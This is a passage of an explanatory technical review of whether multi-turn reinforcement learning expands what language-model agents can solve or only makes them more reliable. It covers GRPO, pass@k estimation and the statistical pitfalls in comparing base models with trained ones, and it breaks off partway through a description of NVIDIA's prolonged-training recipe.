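# Does multi-turn reinforcement learning let AI agents solve tasks their base models never solve?

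## Agents, task rewards and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure shifts the model toward what it did in the attempts that passed. AI developers first applied this at scale to mathematics and programming problems, which a model answers in a single response. They now also apply it to agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, using search engines, terminals or websites. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches a model to solve tasks that were beyond it or only makes it more reliable on tasks it already solved sometimes. For single-response mathematics and code, a good deal of evidence suggests the latter. Researchers still dispute whether agents are different. One reason to doubt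 it is that the training relies on attempts that pass, and a model that never solves a task produces none.

### Models as samplers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program generates text by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Because the draws are random, a model may solve the same problem on three attempts in a hundred and fail on the rest. Whether it can solve a problem therefore depends on its success rate and how many attempts it gets.

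Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a large body of mostly web text. After pretraining, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might just add more questions about capitals. Developers therefore usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before any reinforcement learning. SFT trains the model to imitate example responses, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. For an agent, the examples are records of whole tasks, including the actions taken. Lambert reports that SFT used about a million examples for Tulu 3, an openly documented model, and more than 100,000 reasoning samples for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made reinforcement learning on checkable problems famous.

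SFT also makes the phrase "base model" ambiguous. In these experiments it means the checkpoint (the saved state of a model) from which a reinforcement-learning run starts, which may already have been through SFT or even earlier reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from purely pretrained models in mathematics and already fine-tuned ones in code. A task that one checkpoint never solves may be easy for the checkpoint one stage later. If the SFT examples came from a stronger model, the new ability comes from that model rather than from the reinforcement learning that followed.

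### The agent loop

A program wrapped around a model turns it into an agent. The program scans the model's output for commands, carries them out, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built an early and much-copied version in *ReAct*. Their agent used Wikipedia to answer questions and had three commands: search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Between commands, the model wrote "thoughts", which had no effect outside the text but stayed in it as notes for later steps.

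*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of the director of Film X. The agent searches for the film and finds the director's name, then searches for the director, finds the nationality and finishes. The second search depends on the result of the first, so an agent that has to find both facts by searching cannot answer the question with a single search, however many times it tries.

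One complete attempt like this, including all the agent's actions and the environment's responses, is a trajectory. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) define the loop as follows. At turn t, the agent has a history h_t, which contains the task and every action and observation so far. It samples an action a_t from its policy π(· | h_t), which is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. The environment then returns an observation o_{t+1}. The loop runs for at most T turns, the interaction budget, and then a verifier scores the trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is therefore a product of factors for the agent's actions and factors for the environment's responses, and training changes only the agent's factors.

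A single-turn task has no loop, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a decision problem with one step, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response, and the episode ends. Even a long response is a single turn if nothing from outside enters the text while the model writes. Yue and colleagues, for example, let their models write up to 16,384 tokens on a problem in a single turn. In a multi-turn task, new information arrives during the task, the agent sees only part of the environment at any moment, and an early action changes what it will see later.

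This creates new ways for agents to fail. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of their agent's failures by hand and attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful and 47% to faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same steps without getting out of the loop.

### One update, with eight attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name in *Tulu 3* (2024). A response earns a fixed reward if a program verifies that it is correct, and zero otherwise. The program might compare a final answer with a known one or run unit tests on code. For an agent, it usually checks only how the trajectory ends.

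*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for turning those rewards into changes in the model. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one task and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens it wrote in the two successes more probable and those in the six failures less probable, in proportion to the advantages. After the update, the agent should succeed on this task somewhat more often than one time in four.

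Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt becomes more likely, along with the useful ones. This effect tends to average out over many groups.

GRPO also "clips" its updates, which matters more for the question of new abilities. It stops pushing a token's probability upward once the probability has risen by a set fraction, typically 20%. *DAPO* (2025), the report on a large open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 before the push stops, while a token already at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Rare behaviour therefore becomes more common only slowly, even when it earns a reward, so the team raised the upper limit to 28%.

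### When all eight fail

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the task contributes no reward signal to the update. An attempt that got nine of ten steps right gets the same reward as one that crashed immediately. Eight successes also contribute no signal, because every reward again equals the mean. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) derives the same zero advantage for multi-turn agents that call tools.

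An agent learns from a task only when a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of this as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each one succeeds. With eight attempts, the probability is about 90% when the agent succeeds one time in four, 8% when it succeeds one time in a hundred, and 0.8% when it succeeds one time in a thousand. For small p, it is roughly G times p, so it grows in proportion to group size. With the 64 attempts per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, an agent that succeeds one time in a thousand would have about a 6% chance of producing a mixed group. If p is 0, the probability is zero for any group size.

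Some training systems discard the uninformative groups. *DAPO*, for example, keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed results. This makes each update more useful, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it also concentrates training on tasks of medium difficulty and drops the hardest. *Reinforce-Ada* instead makes more attempts at hard tasks, which works when the success rate is small but not when it is zero. Uninformative groups also become more common among easy tasks as training goes on, because more tasks reach eight successes out of eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training runs, recommends logging the share of groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail from the first step, because learning can stop while the dashboard still looks normal.

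The question arises because the training reinforces things the model already does, so a task that it never solves offers nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) conclude that standard RLVR lacks an effective mechanism for getting past the base model's limits. Their method adds a few worked solutions from a teacher model before the reinforcement learning begins.

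The arithmetic alone does not establish that conclusion. A zero advantage means that a task contributes no learning signal of its own, but the model's success rate on the task can still change because all tasks share the same weights. An agent that learns to read its search results more carefully on easier questions may do the same on a question it had always failed. If it then occasionally succeeds, that question gives GRPO a learning signal. The formula can't be used to determine how much this happens, so researchers have to train agents and measure it.

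### Sharpening and expansion

Sharpening means succeeding more often on tasks that the base model already sometimes solves, while expansion means solving tasks that the base model does not solve within the tested number of attempts. Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish the two. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, a model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 60% may have learned to solve new problems or become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

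A hypothetical benchmark of two tasks shows how to tell them apart. The base model solves task A on 20% of its attempts and never solves task B. Two training runs then have different effects.

| | Task A, per attempt | Task B, per attempt | Average accuracy | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0% | 10% | 49% |
| After sharpening only | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| After expansion | 40% | 40% | 40% | nearly 100% |

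Both runs quadruple the accuracy, so they would tie on a leaderboard. The last column uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds (pass@1 is ordinary accuracy). Given sixteen attempts, the base model almost always solves task A at least once, so the sharpened model has almost no lead. The expanded model solves twice as many tasks as the base model. Researchers therefore plot pass@k for the base and trained models as k grows. If the curves meet, the training mostly sharpened the model. If the trained model stays ahead, the training appears to have expanded what the model can solve, though a base model that fails in every sampled attempt may still have a tiny success rate.

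Training can also make a model unable to solve tasks it could solve before. The set of tasks that a model can solve at least once is its capability boundary, and Yue and colleagues illustrate how it can shrink while accuracy rises. In their illustration, training makes a correct line of reasoning that the base model found only occasionally much more likely on one problem, but stops the model from finding a correct line on another. They found a similar pattern in single-turn tasks, where base models overtook their trained versions at large k. They said that multi-turn interaction with an environment was one change that might alter this result.

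### What hangs on the answer

For Zhai and colleagues, the practical issue is where to put effort. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already solve, the base model limits what the agent can do, and the effort should go into pretraining and data. If it lets the agent solve new tasks, better training algorithms and exploration are worth more, and presumably so are the environments agents train in.

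Lambert describes the first view as an "elicitation" theory, in which the later stages of training draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Lambert compares this to a Formula 1 team that gets a new chassis once a year and spends the season improving the car around it. But Lambert expects the theory to hold only where the later stages use little compute, and they are using more. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the amount used to pretrain its underlying model. By 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling reinforcement learning could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Sharpening alone may be worth the money, because an agent that succeeds on 2% of attempts is nearly useless to someone who cannot tell which attempt worked. Spending on that scale therefore does not show that expansion happens.

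The answer also affects how well a developer can forecast what an agent will be able to do after training, including things nobody wants it to do. If training only sharpens existing abilities, the developer can find them by sampling the base model many times, because the base model already does occasionally whatever the trained agent does reliably. If training expands the set of abilities, sampling will miss some of them, and the developer will discover them only after training. Even in the first case, forecasting can require many samples. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 trajectories takes about 30,000 trajectories to observe at least once with 95% confidence, and each trajectory may involve dozens of tool calls.

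## What it takes to show that a model never solves a task

To compare two models at large k, researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is

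pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task and two succeed. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, but its estimates are too low on average. Pass@k flattens out as the success rate rises, so overestimating the rate raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The combinatorial formula is unbiased, so its estimates would average out to the true value over many repeats of the experiment.

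Although the formula is unbiased, its estimate is 0 for every k when no attempt succeeds (c = 0), whatever the model's true success rate on the task. When k equals n, the formula returns 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, between 128 and 1,024, so their estimates involve the least averaging at the right-hand end, where the base models overtake the trained ones.

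*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula also assumes independent attempts. Agents can break this assumption in ways that single-turn models cannot. If one attempt leaves a file behind or changes an account on a website, the next attempt starts in a different environment.

### Why "never" needs a threshold

No finite number of failures can prove that a success rate is exactly zero, and a language model's success rate almost never is. The model's last step, softmax, takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string up to the length limit, including the correct answers. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. With a vocabulary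 of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular 100-token solution this way would be 1 in 10^500 per attempt.

This undercuts the best-known theoretical argument that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a model can do. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, define a model's support on a problem as the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Write q for the base model and π for the model after RLVR on its own samples. Their support-preservation theorem states that

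supp(π) ⊆ supp(q)

so a correct response with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability after training. The proof goes update by update. Training starts with π equal to q. If a response has zero probability at some point, the model never samples it, so it contributes nothing to the next update and its probability stays at zero. It follows that as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot end up above the base model's.

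With softmax, however, the support of q contains every correct response that fits within the length limit. The theorem then shows only that the trained model's correct responses are among the correct responses, which is true of any model. The corollary is also uninformative, because both models' pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros rarely occur in practice. The proof also does not cover tiny probabilities, which can grow when training on other responses changes the shared weights.

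Wu and colleagues therefore introduce a threshold ε, for example 1 in 10,000, and define the empirical support as the correct responses with a probability above it. Training expands the empirical support if it lifts a correct response from below ε to above it. Experiments can test for this expansion, but theory no longer rules it out. Wu and colleagues do derive an upper limit on how probable a response below the threshold can become after an update. Without added exploration, the limit is e^β(τ + √(2δ)), where τ is the threshold, β is how strongly the update favours rewarded responses, and δ is the cap on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its base.

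That limit is very loose. Even with β near zero, a δ of 0.01 makes the square root about 0.14, so a response's probability could rise from under 1 in 10,000 to 14% without exceeding the limit. Keeping the square root under 1 in 10,000 would require a δ below 0.000000005. Some training runs, including those Yue and colleagues used to compare algorithms, do not penalise divergence from the base model.

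A threshold on the probability of each individual response does not work for long responses. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 10^46. Every long response therefore falls below any usable threshold, even on a task that the model nearly always solves, because its successes are spread over a vast number of different correct responses. A later version of *The Invisible Leash* applies the threshold to the total probability of all correct responses, which is the model's success rate on the task. This makes sense for agents, whose trajectories are long and varied. The same version shows that an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, can push a task over the threshold. The training then makes the task solvable in practice without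 adding any solution that the base model lacked.

### What zero successes rule out

If a model solves a task with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures. A model with a higher success rate would fail all n attempts less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. *REIN* (2026) uses this bound to interpret groups of training attempts that all fail. The bound is 17.07% for 16 attempts and 4.57% for 64. The table extends the calculation and adds the chance that a model fails every attempt at a task it can sometimes solve.

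| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of missing a task solved 1% of the time | Chance of missing a task solved 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 85% | 98% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% | 94% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% | 88% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 0.003% | 36% |

An agent that fails a task 16 times in a row may still be able to solve it one time in six. If a model solves each of 100 tasks 1% of the time, about 53 of them would appear never to be solved after 64 attempts per task.

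Wu and colleagues tested a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of dice puzzles. Its pass@k was zero at four attempts, 48% at 1,024 and 100% at 8,192. A researcher who stopped at four attempts would have concluded that the whole set was outside the model's capability boundary.

Even when a base model has failed a task 1,024 times, sharpening can be mistaken for expansion. The model could still have a success rate of 0.3%, and at that rate about 2% of groups of eight training attempts would contain a success for GRPO to reinforce. With enough groups, training could turn these rare successes into reliable performance on a task the evaluator had recorded as never solved.

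### Tasks chosen because the base model failed

If we take the tasks that the base model failed on every attempt and count how many the trained model solves, we overstate the gain from training, because the base model failed some of those tasks only through bad luck. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result tends to be less extreme when measured again.

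Suppose a base model has a 0.5% success rate on each of 1,000 tasks and makes 128 attempts at each. It will fail every attempt on about 526 of them. If the same model then makes 128 new attempts at each of those 526, it will solve about 249, or 47%, without any training.

The effect is large in real data too. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they left unchanged. They tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems that the larger model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Given another 128 attempts at each problem, the larger model solved 39.2% of them with suggestions and 19.0% without. Compared with the original score of zero, the whole 39.2% would have looked like new ability, even though the larger model solved about half as many problems just by trying again.

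The control is a fresh sample from the base model, with the same number of attempts and the same settings as the trained model. This matters most for benchmarks such as *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which contains only problems that the base model failed to solve in a set number of attempts. The base model's score on those original attempts is zero by construction, so the trained model's score should be compared with the base model's score on the fresh sample.

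In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely it is that luck alone would make a trained model appear to solve new problems. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems from three mathematics benchmarks. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. If training did not change a problem's success rate, and the two sets of attempts contain c successes in total, the chance that all c come from the trained model is C(256, c) / C(512, c). This is 50% for one success, 25% for two, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven.

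Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had exactly one success and only three had five or more. Chen and colleagues conclude that many of the gains are weak but that repeated successes support a meaningful minority. They also count 134 problems that the trained model solved at one or more of six checkpoints, and 68 that it solved at two consecutive evaluated checkpoints. These counts are less persuasive than they look, because the trained model had 1,536 attempts, 256 at each of six checkpoints, while the base model had only 256. Even without any learning, one would also expect repeated success on problems that the base model missed by bad luck. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of going unsolved in the base model's 256 attempts, and then a 72% chance of being solved at each later checkpoint. A fresh sample from the base model would separate these cases from real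 gains.

### Counting wins and losses

Noise also produces false losses, where the base model solves a task by luck and the trained model doesn't. If two models are equally good and get the same number of attempts, false gains and false losses should be about equally common. Counting both therefore helps avoid mistaking luck for improvement, provided nobody chose the tasks based on how one of the models did on them.

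The sign test compares two models using only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. If neither model is better, each is equally likely to be the one that solved a given task, like a fair coin toss. Yue and colleagues list the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version solved on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Both solved 19, the base model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved none. Four fair tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself. Their list for part of a coding benchmark has four problems that only the base model solved and one that only the trained model solved, and a split at least that uneven occurs 37.5% of the time. Combined, the two lists give a split of eight to one, and a split at least that uneven occurs about 4% of the time. The smallest split with a probability below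 5% is six to zero. The paper's stronger evidence is that the same pattern recurs across many benchmarks and model families.

In the run that Chen and colleagues studied, the model had gained 38 problems and lost 152 by the end of training. Chance would produce a split that uneven far less than once in a million runs. This establishes a net loss at 256 attempts, but it does not show that all 38 gains were luck, since a model can acquire some abilities while losing more of others.

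The same counting can also compare success rates. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on 60 problems from two years of AIME, a modified version of a base model was more accurate than the original on 26 problems and less accurate on four, which is very unlikely to be chance. Compared with the model trained with reinforcement learning, the modified version was more accurate on 11 problems and less accurate on 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

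The sign test shows the direction of the difference but not its size, which the paper estimates with a bootstrap. This repeatedly draws a new benchmark of the same length from the existing problems, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. The modified model's pass@256 was 5.9 points above the base model's, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +10.7. More attempts per problem would not narrow such an interval much, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which problems are in the benchmark. Neither the sign test nor the bootstrap captures the variation between training runs, and Chen and colleagues, for example, report a single run per method.

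### Choices that move the result

These calculations take the model's success rate as given, but that rate depends on how the evaluator samples from the model. Temperature rescales the token probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

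Those settings can erase a base model's rare successes. Suppose that solving a task depends on one choice between two tokens, and the base model gives the right one a probability of 4%. At a temperature of 0.6, this drops to about 0.5%. Top-p then sets it to exactly zero, which softmax alone never does, because the wrong token already accounts for more than 95%. The base model will now fail however many attempts it gets. Training may still find the solution if it samples more freely, and Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in the training runs where they compared algorithms. A trained model could thus appear to have gained an ability when training had only reinforced one that the evaluation settings hid. This possible bias does not weaken Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because it would make models appear to expand their abilities, and they found no expansion.

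Labiad and colleagues found a case where sampling settings accounted for an entire reported gain. In earlier work, a method for suggesting ideas to a model had beaten plain repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. When Labiad and colleagues raised these to 1.0 and 0.95 for both methods, the idea-suggesting method did slightly worse than plain sampling for nearly all of 25 pairs of models.

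Looser sampling settings can also hurt the base model. Yue and colleagues found that its performance fell at temperatures above 1.0, as its text became less coherent, while the trained model's performance stayed fairly stable. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped it slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k. The fairest way to compare the models is to test each at several settings and use the ones where it performs best.

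The prompt and the required format can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of a response's final-answer boxes. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, which suggests that some of its apparent failures came from how it presented its answers. Wu and colleagues likewise had to convert fractions and scientific notation and adjust the spacing of digits to score their base models fairly on some puzzles.

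An agent's output format matters during the task as well as at the end. If a base model writes its search commands with the wrong tags, the program does not run them and the model never sees a result. Reinforcement learning can fix this quickly, which helps users, but a few examples in the prompt might have fixed it too. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no examples, to avoid teaching them through the prompt. When a task involves tools, leaving out examples could make a base model look much less capable than it is.

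The choice of checkpoint can matter even more, so a trained model has to be compared with the checkpoint where its reinforcement learning began. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 had clearly higher pass@k than the original at every k they tested. The trained model and its starting checkpoint also need the same tools and the same number of turns. Lin and Xu (2025) prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that access to a tool can itself let a model reach new solutions, and Zhai and colleagues' measure, Pass@(k,T), accounts for the number of turns.

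Finally, a checker that looks only at the final answer will sometimes accept a lucky guess, and this becomes more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include a correct one 99% of the time. A model that gives more varied answers is also more likely to guess correctly at least once. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR made final answers less varied in every comparison they ran, so part of a base model's lead at large k could come from lucky guesses.

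Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore does not explain most of the base model's rare successes, although the AIME sample is very small. Yue and colleagues consider code a safer test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

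## Single-turn mathematics and code under short and prolonged training

Most studies of this question in agents respond to the finding by Yue and colleagues that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem (large k). Yue and colleagues tested the models on mathematics, code and problems that include images.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that had run GRPO on school-level and competition problems. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. For code, they used a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder, a stronger model with 14 billion parameters. For images,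 they trained a Qwen vision model on geometry.

The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong results on AIME 2024 started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that test, and the base models still overtook them. Code and image problems showed the same pattern. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems that it solved nearly every time, but also more that it never solved.

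Their most controlled experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others from the same source.

| Training steps | Accuracy, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Accuracy, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
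| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by only three points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. By step 450, at 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times.

Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with five other algorithms and found that held-out pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, all six scored slightly above the base model. This experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that training did not expand the boundary than that training shrank it, at least until the model had seen the same problems many times.

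### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that every line of reasoning the trained models use is already present in the base model's distribution. Part of their evidence is a test based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 0.83.

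They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, sampled 16 responses to each from a base model and its trained version, and measured the perplexity of all these responses under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write.

Two problems are very few for such a broad claim. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely step that the solution depends on. For example, if a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20 and one token's probability falls from nearly 1 to one in a million, the solution becomes a million times less likely, but its perplexity rises only to about 1.22. The test shows that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's tokens on average, but not that it would produce the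 decisive step.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained a lead from training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which Yue and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned new reasoning patterns, but their comparison did not hold the training data constant. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on one dataset of 103,000 problems, once with SFT and once with DAPO's version of reinforcement learning. At 256 attempts, SFT gained at least as many questions as it lost on each of the six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning had net gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and net losses on the other four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning led by 41% to 36% at one attempt, but SFT led by 67% to 55% at 256. Training on the same problems can therefore broaden what a model solves if it includes worked solutions as well as a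 check on the answer.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this gives base models too much credit, because they often reach the right answer through faulty or incomplete reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before its answer, is also correct. It uses the usual estimator, but c counts only the attempts that pass both checks. If a model gets five right answers in 1,024 attempts at a problem, all through faulty reasoning, its pass@1,024 on that problem is 1 and its CoT-Pass@1,024 is 0.

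They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and the DAPO team's trained version of it. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one several times. They tried three rules for combining the verdicts: at least one approval, a majority, or unanimity. With ordinary pass@k, they reproduced the crossover. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

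The other benchmarks gave less support. On two easier sets, the base model soon found valid solutions, which left the trained model little room to do better. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers.

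They also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that an attempt with correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α, an attempt with incorrect reasoning does so with probability β, and α is larger than β. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is

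correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.87 and −0.21. GRPO therefore makes correct reasoning more common even though it never checks the reasoning. However, the theorem requires a group with mixed results, and if p is zero there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The theorem explains how training could make occasional correct reasoning more frequent, but not how a model could find reasoning it never produced.

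Wen and colleagues reproduced the DAPO run and labelled a training question "hard" if the base model had failed it 64 times in a row. Accuracy on the hard questions rose during training, and so did the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning behind them. This counts as expansion at 64 attempts, but the base model could still have been solving such questions a few percent of the time, and both gains were measured on questions used in training.

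Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection, and three of their findings count against it as a general explanation. They read the base model's rare successes by hand and found at least one valid solution for most of the problems. They also removed the AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning, and the crossover remained on the 18 of 30 that were left. The crossover also appeared in code, where lucky guesses are very unlikely.

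These results don't quite contradict those of Wen and colleagues. The hand-checked models were much smaller, and they solved only six or seven hard AIME problems. The stricter measure covers more problems but depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge, which its developers name as a key limitation. The measure requires reasoning to be complete as well as correct, so a judge biased toward fully written-out solutions could also mark down a base model that skips steps. Wen and colleagues' objection weakens the case that RLVR shrinks what a model can do on hard mathematics, but it does little to explain the code results.

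Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting result in code from AceReason-Nemotron, another RLVR-trained model. Its developers reported that its pass@k stayed above the base model's on recent programming problems at up to 1,024 attempts.

### Thousands of steps instead of hundreds

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model solve problems its base model can't. NVIDIA's ProRL project tested this. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too narrow a range of tasks and had stopped before the models had explored much.

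NVIDIA's report on the training, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes the recipe. The base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training set had about 136,000 problems:

- 40,000 in mathematics
- 24,000 in code
- 25,000 in science
- 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 types
- 10,000 exercises in following instructions

The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, an open collection of puzzle generators. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours for the first version and reached 3,000 steps for a second version.

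Long runs of this kind tend to stall because the model's outputs become too similar for GRPO to learn from. To prevent this, the NVIDIA team sampled at a high temperature, let rare tokens gain probability faster than usual, and discarded problems the model always solved or always failed. They also added a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, which kept the outputs varied.

That penalty increasingly dominates the update as the model moves further from the reference, until the model can hardly change. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained and reset the optimiser, the part of the program that tracks past updates. After each reset, the penalty measured distance from the new copy, so the model could drift a long way from its base over several resets.

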